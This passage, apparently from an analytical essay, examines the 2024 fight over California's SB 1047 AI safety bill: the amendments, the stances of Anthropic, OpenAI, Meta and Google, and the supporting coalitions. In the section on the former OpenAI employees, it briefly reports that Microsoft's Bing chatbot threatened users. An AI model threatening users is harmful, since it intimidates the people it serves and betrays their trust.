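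Self-interest also explains why startups fought a bill that would not have regulated them. They build products on open models that others pay to train. If the bill made Meta less willing to publish its Llama models, as Meta told legislators it would, those startups would lose free access to new models. Exempting small companies from the bill could not remove that risk.

The investors' campaign also spread its own wording. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* describes a website Andreessen Horowitz launched with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. In June the firm had written that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development and have a downstream chilling effect". A September *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* repeated twenty-six consecutive words of that sentence, although the legislature had since rewritten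 the shutdown duty and the derivative-model rule. The signatories may have believed every word, but the repetition makes the number of signatures a poor measure of how many people had judged the final bill for themselves.

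## July and August 2024: AI companies take positions and the bill is amended

The companies that trained the largest models had already promised to do much of what SB 1047 would have required. Anthropic had a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Under each policy, the company assesses new models for the ability to cause a catastrophe and adds precautions if a model has it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publish such policies. The companies had also made promises to the White House in 2023, and LAist reported that they had voluntary testing agreements with government leaders in Germany, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

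Despite these similar promises, the companies took different sides. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for many changes, got roughly half of them, and then cautiously concluded that the bill was probably worth passing.

### Anthropic's July letter

On 23 July, Hank Dempsey, who led Anthropic's state and local policy work, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In the letter, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed. The company said it "may or may not" support a bill with only some of them.

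Anthropic agreed with Wiener about the danger. It thought most current models could not yet cause a catastrophe but models in the near future probably could. It also wrote that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage the risk, so some regulation was necessary.

Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to act against a developer before any damage has occurred. Under the July text, the Attorney General could seek large penalties from a developer whose safety protocol was inadequate. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate protocol contained. Its leaders had spent months drafting its Responsible Scaling Policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. The company saw a substantial risk that the bill and the state agencies would "simply be wrong" about what prevents a catastrophe.

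Anthropic doubted the competence and motives of the proposed Frontier Model Division. In its view, the division would have a broad, vague mandate and no first-hand experience building frontier models. Anthropic thought people could reasonably worry that the division's "opinions or political agenda" would lead it to harm startups and independent developers as well as the large companies.

#### Liability in place of inspection

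Anthropic wanted the state to rely on deterrence. Every developer of a model costing more than $100 million would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability, even if a terrorist had used the model.

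On this point, Anthropic disagreed with the critics who had compared AI models to electric motors and word processors. It accepted that a court should not blame a laptop manufacturer for an attack planned on its laptop, because the manufacturer cannot prevent it. But a developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought the developer had a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. This argument is strongest for companies that keep their model weights secret.

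Anthropic trusted companies' knowledge more than their motives. It expected them to find better precautions than a state office would, provided they would lose money if they failed. It added that honest sceptics could ignore risks they did not believe in, "though they do so at their own peril". This is the weakest part of the proposal, because most of the risk would fall on other people and a company cannot lose more than it owns, however much damage it causes.

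#### The smaller requests

Many of the other changes would have made compliance easier. Anthropic wanted 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours, because a short deadline would distract the people dealing with the incident. It wanted to drop the rule on uniform prices, which had little to do with catastrophes, and the checks on cloud customers, which it believed duplicated federal requirements. It also proposed letting companies keep a few copies of a model in highly secure storage if a court ordered them to delete it.

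The company also wanted to change wording that could be read as barring outside experts from testing a model until it had already been tested. It objected to having to describe tests in reproducible detail before a training run that might last months. It wrote that safety protocols were still "wet clay" and that strict rules could lock in bad practices.

Anthropic's request on whistleblowers would have shifted power from employees to management. The July text protected staff who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law. Anthropic wanted to protect only reports of false statements about the safety protocol or failures to follow it, fearing that broader protection would encourage spurious reports and leaks of trade secrets. The Markup (2024) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about whistleblowers in their own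 letters.

### What the legislature changed

Wicks's committee passed the bill on 15 August with amendments that Wiener said took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times article *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024). The legislature amended the text on 19 and 22 August. The table compares the legislature's 3 July version with its final version.

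| Provision | Text of 3 July | Final text | Anthropic's July request |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; the existing Government Operations Agency sets thresholds and audit rules, with a nine-member board | Abolish the division; let the agency raise the thresholds |
| Annual statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury, to the division | No perjury clause; to the Attorney General | Remove perjury |
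| Legal standard | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" | Judge reasonable care partly by the quality of the protocol |
| Civil penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of training compute, then up to 30%; no harm needed | Same percentages, but only for harm or an imminent risk | Narrow enforcement before harm |
| Court orders against a developer | Only after harm or for an imminent risk | No such condition | Narrow enforcement before harm |
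| Independent audits | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2026, with binding state rules to follow | None |
| Safety protocol | Copy to the division | Redacted copy published | Publish a redacted copy |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Required | Remove |
| Uniform prices | Required | Removed | Remove |

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the bill's focus from results to conduct. Under the July text, a developer's protocol had to provide good grounds for believing that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. Reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence law, requires the precautions that a careful company would take. A developer that had taken those precautions but whose model still caused harm would have had a better defence under the final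 text.

Some of the amendments increased the state's powers. Under the July version, a court could have ordered a developer to change, shut down or delete a model only if the model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text had no such condition, so the Attorney General could have asked a court to make a developer fix a poor protocol before any harm occurred. KQED reported that the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe, which is right about penalties but too broad because it overlooks court orders.

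The legislature may have weakened the bill's penalties more than Anthropic asked. Anthropic's letter listed a few reasons for the state to act before harm occurred, including a company's failure to publish a protocol or follow its own, but it did not specify the punishment. Under the final text, such a company would have risked a court order, but it would have faced a civil penalty only if its failure caused harm or an imminent risk.

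The legislature also strengthened independent verification by bringing the first audits forward two years and requiring the Government Operations Agency to write binding rules for them. The agency would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue those rules, so the first audits could have taken place before the rules were issued. Auditors would have checked whether developers complied with all their safety duties, including the duty to take reasonable care, but developers would not have had to adopt the auditors' recommendations.

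The legislature's account of the danger stayed the same. Both versions contain an identically worded finding that AI without proper human control could help to create biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons. The $500 million damage threshold also stayed. The final text added the requirement that a model "materially" enable the harm, which limits liability but does not imply that catastrophe is less likely.

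### The penalty on a $100 million model

For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, about the smallest the bill covered, the maximum civil penalty would be 10 per cent of that cost, or $10 million, for a first violation and $30 million for each later one.

| Event | Maximum penalty, 3 July | Maximum penalty, final text |
|---|---|---|
| First violation: an inadequate protocol, with no harm and no imminent risk | $10 million | None, but a court can order a correction |
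| First violation: the inadequate protocol creates an imminent risk | $10 million | $10 million |
| Later violation: a failure that causes harm | $30 million, plus damages | $30 million, plus damages |

The harm in the last row includes any bodily injury or property damage that the violation caused, so a penalty would not have required a critical harm. For a disaster at the $500 million threshold, the penalty for a first violation would equal only 2 per cent of the damage, so most of the deterrence would have to come from liability for damages.

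A second calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the state gave up by dropping penalties that applied before any harm occurred. Suppose better safeguards would cost a company $5 million and remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $100 billion. The safeguards are worth $10 million to the public. But if the company owns only $10 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 million and it saves money by leaving the safeguards out. Under the July text, a 50 per cent chance of a $10 million penalty for the poor protocol would have raised the company's expected loss to $6 million, more than the cost of the safeguards.

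The calculation assumes that the state can recognise a poor protocol. If it cannot, the threat of a penalty may make the company spend $5 million on the wrong safeguards, which is what Anthropic feared.

### Anthropic's second letter

On 21 August Anthropic sent another letter, this time from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to Newsom. Anthropic (2024) described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but it was not certain and did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

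The first benefit Anthropic listed was honesty from companies about their safety practices. Some companies still had no safety policy or had been vague about theirs. Nothing stopped a company from publishing misleading statements about its policy or test results, and the public and lawmakers had no way to check them. Anthropic saw very little downside in requiring each company to adopt a protocol of its own design and tell the truth about it. It also expected the liability rule to push companies to invest in research on reducing risk.

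Anthropic's remaining doubts were mostly about officials' discretion. It worried that the Government Operations Agency could use its audit rules to bring back some of the control that the Frontier Model Division would have had. It called the Attorney General's power to seek court orders "a vector for overreach", although it considered the enforcement powers as a whole much narrower than before. The legislature had kept the cloud checks, the 72-hour deadline and broad protection for whistleblowers. Anthropic now thought these burdens were probably manageable "if the executive branch takes a judicious approach to implementation". It urged the state not to use the law for unrelated goals.

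In the four weeks between Anthropic's letters, the bill changed more than the company's estimate of the risk from AI. In July Anthropic saw a strong likelihood that models would become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and in August it wrote that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years. The company was no less concerned in August, though its second estimate does not look much more alarming than its first.

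### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI announced its opposition on the same day, in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on safe development but argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It trusted federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the National Security Council to understand biological and nuclear risks, and feared that states would compete with them for a few experts. It cited its voluntary commitments to the White House and its support for a Senate bill to strengthen the U.S. AI Safety Institute as evidence of progress without SB 1047. It suggested that states address issues such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

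In *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Scott Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision of the bill", and argued that the bill only asked large laboratories to carry out tests they had already promised. He was nearly right that OpenAI's letter criticised no provision. Kwon mentioned the safety protocols, the Attorney General and the new board, but his complaint was that a state would be in charge of them.

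Wiener was less convincing on whether companies would leave California. He pointed out that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. But OpenAI had also quoted Representative Zoe Lofgren's warning that companies might "simply not release models in California", and Wiener's point does not rule that out.

OpenAI sent its letter after the Frontier Model Division had been removed from the bill. No amendment could have met the company's main objection, because a state legislature cannot create a federal regulator. The letter is consistent with sincerely trusting federal experts more than Californian ones, but also with wanting no binding rules and expecting Congress to pass none. In 2026 OpenAI asked for stronger rules.

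Meta had opposed the bill since late June. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, wrote that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI, as quoted in *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), and would make developers liable for situations they could not prevent. He also complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. He argued that there were no established benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required, and that industry and governments were still working out which to use.

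Anthropic said almost the same as Meta about the state of the science. Meta treated the lack of agreed standards as a reason to oppose the bill, while Anthropic wanted to let each company write its own protocol and hold it responsible for the results. The August amendments moved the bill towards Anthropic's approach. Meta declined to discuss them with the Los Angeles Times. A week earlier, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, had told the newspaper that Meta agreed with Wiener's goals but that this was "a really hard bill to red line and fix".

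The amendments still left a large problem for Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models. Llama 3 had been downloaded 20 million times since April. Under the final text, Meta would still have had to take reasonable care over what other people did with copies of any covered model it released. This duty affected Anthropic and OpenAI less because they mainly sold access to models running on their own computers. Meta therefore had a commercial reason to keep opposing a bill that Anthropic could accept, whatever either company thought of California's officials.

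Google warned legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, Local News Matters reported. This argument is about the burden on AI companies and does not show whether Google feared the law itself or the people who would enforce it. In the following weeks, some employees of the large AI companies publicly disagreed with their employers over the bill.

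### Musk's endorsement

Elon Musk backed the bill on 26 August, two days before the Assembly passed it. He wrote that the decision was "a tough call" that would upset some people, but that California should "probably" pass the bill because of the risk to the public, according to Fortune (2024). He added that he had supported AI regulation for more than 20 years, as he would for any potentially dangerous technology.

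Musk owned xAI, which was building models large enough that the law would probably have applied to them. He said he supported the bill because of the danger of AI. General trust in government is an unlikely explanation, since he had fought American securities and aviation regulators for years. Self-interest is harder to rule out. Musk was suing OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and a law that slowed the leading laboratories might have helped a newer rival like xAI, though it would also have burdened xAI as it caught up.

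Musk's endorsement provides little evidence of the amendments' effect, because he did not mention the Frontier Model Division or the new penalty rules and had taken no prominent position on the earlier text.

### Who changed position

The August amendments were close to a natural experiment, because the legislature removed the proposed regulator from the bill and limited the penalties without changing the bill's description of the danger.

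Anthropic's response to the amendments fits the trust explanation. It had named the division and pre-harm enforcement as its main objections, and it changed its position after the legislature removed the first and narrowed the second.

Most other opponents did not change their position. The R Street Institute is a difficult case for the trust explanation. Its earlier coalition had feared that the Frontier Model Division would search companies' finances, but after the division was removed, the institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* still asked for a veto, jointly with Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and other groups. The groups now also complained that the legislature had reduced CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster, to "a mere feasibility study". They could argue that the Attorney General and the Government Operations Agency still had too much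 power. Their continued opposition would also make sense if the division had never been their main reason for opposing the bill.

A business coalition explained more clearly why it had not changed its position. Its letter of 23 August, published by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, acknowledged the changes on perjury and on the timing of training but objected to "untenable liability risks" (CCIA, 2024). Anthropic's approach relied on liability, giving an agency less power to judge precautions in advance and leaving more of the judgment to courts after a disaster. That reassures people who distrust agencies, but does little to reassure a company that fears prosecutors and juries.

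The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) called the bill premature and said it duplicated federal work, objections that the amendments did not address. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the legislature with adding "flexibility and clarity" but still saw substantial problems in the bill's basic design. Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments were "more about optics than substance". He thought they would appease a couple of leading AI companies but do little for universities and open-source developers.

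Anthropic's change of position is good evidence that something besides risk mattered, but it does not show that risk was unimportant. Under the inequality from the first section, a person supports the law when p × q × L > C. Suppose that L is 1,000, q is 0.1, and the amendments cut the cost C from 5 to 3. Someone who puts p, the chance of catastrophe, at 4 per cent expects a benefit of 4 and moves from opposition to support, while someone who puts it at 1 per cent expects a benefit of 1 and stays opposed. If Anthropic was more worried than the other companies, the same amendments could have changed its position but not theirs, even if they all distrusted the regulator equally.

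Commercial motives are also hard to rule out. The legislature wrote some of the amendments to satisfy Anthropic, so the company's change of position was partly a bargain. A company would ask for the right to write its own protocol if it thought regulators were incompetent or if it wanted to avoid regulation. Anthropic described the burden of the amended bill as feasible "for companies like ours". It already had a safety policy, and the law would have forced competitors without one to bear similar costs. Supporting a safety law could also strengthen Anthropic's reputation for caution.

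Compliance costs alone cannot explain why the companies took different positions. OpenAI and Google had safety policies similar to Anthropic's, and the amendments would have made the law easier for them to follow too, yet neither came to favor it. Anthropic also does not seem to have followed its investors. Telecomlive's *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs* noted that it had backing from Amazon and from Google's parent company, Alphabet. Both investors run large cloud businesses, which would have gained if the legislature had granted Anthropic's request to drop the checks on cloud customers. The legislature kept the checks, and Anthropic still told Newsom that the bill was probably worth its costs.

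## August and September 2024: scientists, laboratory employees, actors and unions back the bill

While Anthropic was negotiating changes to the text, SB 1047 gained supporters who would never have to comply with it. Four well-known professors endorsed it on 7 August, and two former OpenAI employees followed two weeks later. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies joined them, along with actors, parents and women's groups. The legislature had finished amending the bill by then, so the September supporters could only ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic's requests for changes had shown which provisions it cared about, but the main evidence of these later supporters' motives is the reasons they gave.

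### Four professors warn of severe risks

*Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of both legislative houses that the next generation of AI posed "severe risks" if companies developed it carelessly. It called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Stuart Russell wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Lawrence Lessig is a Harvard law professor who founded Creative Commons.

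They thought the risks "probable and significant enough" to require testing, and saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years. They also argued that companies had "massive incentives" not to take adequate precautions. They cited Boeing as a case where regulators had relaxed their rules and let industry regulate itself, with "horrific" results. Bengio told TIME he worried that companies would not solve the problem on their own while "locked in their race for market share".

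In their letter, the professors warned against blindly trusting companies but also praised the bill for relying on companies' own risk assessments. These positions are compatible only if someone else has the final say after a company assesses its own safety. SB 1047 roughly worked that way, because auditors, whistleblowers and courts could all challenge a developer's assessment.

Some investors had dismissed the dangers as science fiction. The professors replied that if the investors were right, companies should not mind a law that held them accountable for preventing those dangers. That is a good answer to someone who trusts officials and juries to recognise a harmless model, but Andrew Ng did not, so it gave him no reason to change his mind.

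This letter fits the risk explanation and the trust explanation equally well. People as worried as Hinton and Bengio could support a law that removed only a small share of the danger, even if they thought fairly well of OpenAI and Google.

### Two former employees answer OpenAI

OpenAI came out against the bill on 21 August. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had already resigned from the company, replied the next day in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024). They wrote that they had joined OpenAI to make its powerful systems safe and had left because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop" them.

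They wrote that OpenAI had promised cautious releases, but GPT-4 was released too early in India, in breach of the company's own safety procedures. The company had claimed to have strict internal security despite a major breach, and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns. When they resigned, it had told them to give up their right ever to criticise it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. They also mentioned that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on OpenAI's technology, had threatened users.

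The India example is the most relevant to SB 1047, because the bill would have required developers to follow their own written safety protocols. The demand for silence relates to the bill's whistleblower clause, which was important to Saunders and Kokotajlo because they argued that employees would be the first to know if a laboratory did something seriously unsafe. The Bing example is weaker, since a rude chatbot is poor evidence of how a company would handle a model that could help make a weapon. The two men conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but attributed this to the limits of existing models rather than to the companies' precautions.

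OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position, according to TechCrunch's *Disappointed but not surprised*, and repeated that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because it matters to national security. In June, when Kokotajlo and others published the "right to warn" letter, the company had pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline, KION reported, but a company hotline is of limited use to employees who think the company's leaders are the problem.

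Saunders and Kokotajlo are the clearest case for the trust explanation among the bill's supporters. By their own account, when they joined OpenAI they already believed it was building extremely powerful and potentially dangerous systems, but thought the company could be part of the solution. By the time they resigned, they had changed their minds about the company. Saunders (2024) told a U.S. Senate committee on 17 September that he had "lost faith that by themselves they will make responsible decisions". Their fear of the technology may also have grown as the models improved, and people who have left an employer in anger may remember their reasons selectively. But Kokotajlo gave much the same reason in June, two months before OpenAI announced its opposition to the bill.

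### Employees who disagreed with their employers

On 9 September a larger group published a short statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signatories, all current or former employees of AI companies. They included Hinton, who had worked at Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led an OpenAI team on controlling highly capable AI; Rob Keele, the head of legal at Musk's xAI; and Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic.

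The signatories believed that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons, and that it was "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for these risks and adopt reasonable safeguards. An employee who fully trusted their own laboratory could have held both views and signed, perhaps hoping that the law would bring careless competitors up to the same standard.

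The statement is more useful as evidence about self-interest, because some signatories publicly contradicted their employers. Of the 113 people who had signed at publication, 37 worked for companies that opposed the bill, including 19 at Google DeepMind, according to Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill*. These employees were a small, self-selected group, so their signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues thought.

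### Actors and unions join

SAG-AFTRA, the union of American screen actors and performers, had more experience of fighting over AI than almost any other supporter of the bill. Its members struck for 118 days in 2023, partly over AI, and won a rule that studios need a performer's informed consent to make a digital replica. In the week of the employees' statement, the union wrote to Newsom to support SB 1047 on behalf of 160,000 members, in a letter published in The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI* (2024). The union mentioned the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, but its examples of harm to its own members were deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses.

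SB 1047 did nothing about either. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reported that the union was following 18 other state and federal AI bills, mostly on subjects such as replicas and copyright, and that SB 1047 was the first AI bill it had backed outside its own industry. On 17 September, Newsom visited the union's headquarters and signed two bills it had fought for. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires performers' consent for digital replicas and the other protects the voices and likenesses of performers who have died.

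A week later, on 24 September, more than 125 people from the entertainment industry published an open letter asking Newsom to sign SB 1047. They included J.J. Abrams, Jane Fonda, Pedro Pascal, union president Fran Drescher and 12 members of the union's national board. They thanked Newsom for the replica laws and wrote that SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024). They reminded him that they had voted for him and said they hoped he would stand up for more than "a few Silicon Valley giants".

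If the actors had cared only about their likenesses, they could have stopped backing the bill on 17 September. A union might still want a precedent for regulating AI companies, because it would strengthen the union's position in the next dispute over jobs or voices. That is also self-interest, though less direct than a company's interest in avoiding penalties.

Individual actors gave different reasons. Mark Ruffalo mentioned terrorist attacks, lost jobs and deepfakes in an Instagram post, the Daily Dot reported, and told Newsom not to "bow to the billionaires". The comedian Adam Conover said that much of the talk about a robot uprising was "fluff and BS and marketing", but that the billionaires running the industry were creating real risks and doing too little to prevent them. His position fits the trust explanation well, because he supported the bill even though he rejected the most dramatic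 fears.

Other unions also backed the bill, including the Service Employees International Union (SEIU), with nearly two million members, and the California Federation of Labor Unions. Their main concern was probably employment. In January 2025, more than 200 trade unionists and technologists met in Sacramento and discussed how AI and other technology threatened workers, according to The Markup's *Fearing AI will take their jobs, workers plan a long battle* (2025). SB 1047 did not protect jobs from AI, but the unions, like the actors, had reasons unrelated to bioweapons for wanting limits on AI companies.

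### The comparison with social media

Several women's and parents' groups thought governments had acted too late on social media and were about to repeat the mistake with AI. In a letter to Newsom on 17 September, ParentsTogether Action (2024), which represents more than three million families, complained of "always playing catch up" with forces that had little regard for children, and saw a rare chance to act before the damage was done.

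The National Organization for Women (NOW), which has around 500,000 members, made a similar comparison. Its president, Christian Nunes, also argued that the dangers AI experts described would disproportionately affect women. She told The Verge that she saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable. Fund Her, which raises money to elect progressive women, warned of a race to build an "independent thinking AI", after which safeguards would come too late.

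Women's organisations were divided on the bill. The California branch of the National Association of Women Business Owners (NAWBO-CA) asked the Assembly to reject it. NAWBO-CA (2024) feared that members who used AI would violate the certification requirements, although those requirements applied to the developers of very large models and not to their customers.

The history of social media gives reasons to distrust legislators as well as technology companies. After the veto, Nunes recalled in *Gov. Newsom Fails to Protect Women* that Congress had a chance to regulate social media early but "could not grasp how it worked". An opponent of SB 1047 could have used the same sentence to argue that politicians should leave AI alone. Nunes drew the opposite conclusion because she thought doing nothing had been worse.

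Fund Her's president, Valerie McGinty, told The Verge that people should listen to the experts, who in her view cared more about the public than technology executives who were "skimping on AI safety". Most people cannot work out the chance of a catastrophe themselves, so their estimate depends on whom they believe. For supporters like McGinty, the risk and trust explanations overlap, because trusting Hinton more than an AI company's managers leads to a higher estimate of the danger.

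### Who should judge whether a model is safe

The supporters disagreed about what AI might do and how soon, but they all believed that a company should not be the final judge of its own safety. Ayrapetyan and Friedlander (2024) put this most bluntly on 19 September in *Governor Newsom Time for AI to progress*, citing "the tech industry's inability to self-regulate". They wrote on behalf of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, and an association of voice actors. They also asked Newsom to sign a separate bill that would make companies disclose their training data.

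A year later, Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called the bill's supporters "a motley crew" and noted that people outside the companies often find this argument convincing.

| Supporter | Date in 2024 | Main reason given | Explanation that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell | 7 August | Severe risks, and companies' incentives to neglect them | Risk and trust equally |
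| Saunders and Kokotajlo | 22 August | OpenAI had broken its promises | Trust |
| About 120 current and former AI company employees | 9 September | Severe risks that companies can feasibly test for | Risk at least as well as trust |
| SAG-AFTRA | September | Harm its members had already suffered from AI | Trust, or the union's interest in a precedent |
| NOW and Fund Her | September | Experts' warnings; social media | Risk and trust equally |
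| ParentsTogether Action | 17 September | Governments always act too late against companies | Mostly trust |
| Center for AI and Digital Policy and the voice actors | 19 September | The industry cannot regulate itself | Trust |
| More than 125 entertainers | 24 September | Grave threats; the power of technology companies | Mixed; trust for Conover |

The supporters wrote far more about the companies' faults than about the state's ability to regulate them. Opponents had written at length about their worries over boards, prosecutors and juries. The supporters mostly replied that Congress would not act and that California had led before, on issues such as privacy, clean energy and guns. They rarely explained why the Attorney General's office or the Government Operations Agency would be good at judging a frontier model. Distrusting OpenAI is a reason to want somebody else to check its work, but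 it is not evidence that a state agency can do so well. The supporters may have thought that publishing safety protocols and protecting whistleblowers would help even if the agency was mediocre. Saunders and Kokotajlo came closest to arguing this when they wrote that the public needed accurate information rather than voluntary disclosures.

Companies that relied on large AI companies' models also took both sides. Notion, which makes office software and builds on other companies' models, endorsed the bill because it regulated only the few well-funded companies that trained the largest models and left startups alone. The sponsors quoted Notion's letter on their campaign page, *What people are saying*. Many of the startups that signed Y Combinator's letter also built on other companies' models, but they opposed the bill because they feared it would cut off their supply of open models.

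### How the sponsors assembled the alliance

The most detailed account of how the alliance came together is openly partisan. Scott Alexander wrote it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, drawing on anonymous sources in the campaign for the bill. It begins with Wiener attending San Francisco gatherings where young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the future of AI. The Center for AI Safety brought technical expertise. Economic Security California Action wanted the benefits of AI shared widely and proposed CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Alexander wrote that "someone made some kind of deal" to combine the two groups' wishes in one bill, but he did not know who.

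That bargain helps explain why the bill combined safety protocols, meant to prevent harms such as cyberattacks, with CalCompute, meant to help universities that cannot afford computing power. It also gave progressive organisations a reason to support the bill even if they were unsure whether AI could cause human extinction. ParentsTogether Action, for example, praised both the investment in public infrastructure and the safety tests.

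Two weeks before Newsom's deadline, the sponsors' page *Help spread the word!* asked creators and influencers to record short videos, and offered them talking points or a draft script. Andreessen Horowitz had similarly offered voters a form letter against the bill. Videos and letters based on someone else's script are weak evidence of what the people sending them think. The Hollywood letter looks more independent, but the evidence for this comes from an anonymous and sympathetic source. This person, who was in contact with the celebrities, told The Verge that one of the signatories wrote the letter and that many of them had read the whole bill.

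By the time of the veto on 29 September, the coalition was much larger than the forty or so organisations on the April list. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024) lists more than 70 academic researchers, 100 youth leaders and 180 artists, as well as more than 4,000 calls to the governor's office in September. These figures come from the bill's sponsors, who published them to show that Newsom had ignored the public. The youth leaders had joined through Encode Justice, whose vice president, Sunny Gandhi, said that young people should not inherit a world "bearing the costs of what gets broken along the way".

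### The charge that a small movement was behind the bill

Opponents thought the effective altruism movement was behind this seemingly broad coalition. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and some concentrate on the risk that AI could destroy humanity. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the Center for AI Safety received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the movement. When someone posted a list of affiliated groups that supported the bill, some of them funded by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, Y Combinator's chief executive Garry Tan responded, "EA just doing EA things." In August, Fortune (2024) described the fuller criticism that the movement's focus on extinction leads to laws that punish model developers instead of addressing how people use the models.

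The critics were largely right about where the bill came from. Even Alexander's friendly account puts people worried about extinction at the centre of the campaign. One reply was that these people were not motivated by money. According to Alexander, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave up about $20 million of shares in an AI company after opponents called them a conflict of interest. That counters an accusation of greed but doesn't address Tan's complaint, which was about ideology.

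The movement could not have produced this coalition by itself. Economic Security California Action had its own aims from the start, and SEIU had its own reasons to distrust large companies. Fear of extinction explains why a small group put so much effort into the bill, but distrust of technology companies better explains why so many others were willing to help.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill and later advised the White House on AI, saw the same breadth as a weakness. In an essay that Alexander quoted at length, Ball complained that Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred actors who knew little about catastrophic risk, and that some did not believe in it. He thought they simply disliked AI. After the veto, he warned safety advocates against "an unholy alliance with the unions and the misinformation crusaders".

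Conover shows that Ball was right about the disbelief. It is reasonable to guess that some of the actors disliked AI in general, but not that all of them did. Jason George, an actor on the union's board who had helped to negotiate the end of the strike, told The Verge that he was not afraid of AI and only wanted guardrails. The consent rule the actors had won fits that attitude, since it lets studios make digital replicas as long as they get permission first.

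Alexander answered that the two camps had moved towards each other. Safety advocates, he said, had begun to worry about nearer dangers such as bioterrorism, and their opposition to some of the largest technology companies had shown the left that they were not working for those companies. He quoted Nathan Robinson, the editor of the socialist magazine *Current Affairs*, who had long distrusted Silicon Valley's promises and used to dismiss most claims about AI as hype. Robinson changed his mind after using the technology and finding it "very powerful". Unlike Saunders and Kokotajlo, who had feared the technology before they lost trust in a company, Robinson began with distrust and took AI safety seriously only when he came to think the danger was greater.

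## August 2024: Democrats divide over whether a state should regulate frontier AI

The unions and progressive groups that asked Newsom to sign SB 1047 usually had Democrats on their side, but this bill divided the party. Democrats held the governorship and large majorities in both houses of the legislature. Wiener and the best-known politicians who opposed him were all Democrats. In August 2024, nine of California's 40 Democrats in the U.S. House of Representatives came out against the bill, including former Speaker Nancy Pelosi. London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco, joined them at the end of the month.

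### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Zoe Lofgren, who represents San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House science committee, which oversees AI policy. On 7 August she sent Wiener a letter, which House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She wrote that she rarely commented on state bills and had not expected this one to advance so fast.

Lofgren saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties, but plenty of evidence that AI was already spreading misinformation and discriminating against people. She also thought the science of testing was too young to support a law. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had not finished its guidance, and developers had no standard test to determine with confidence whether a model could cause a critical harm.

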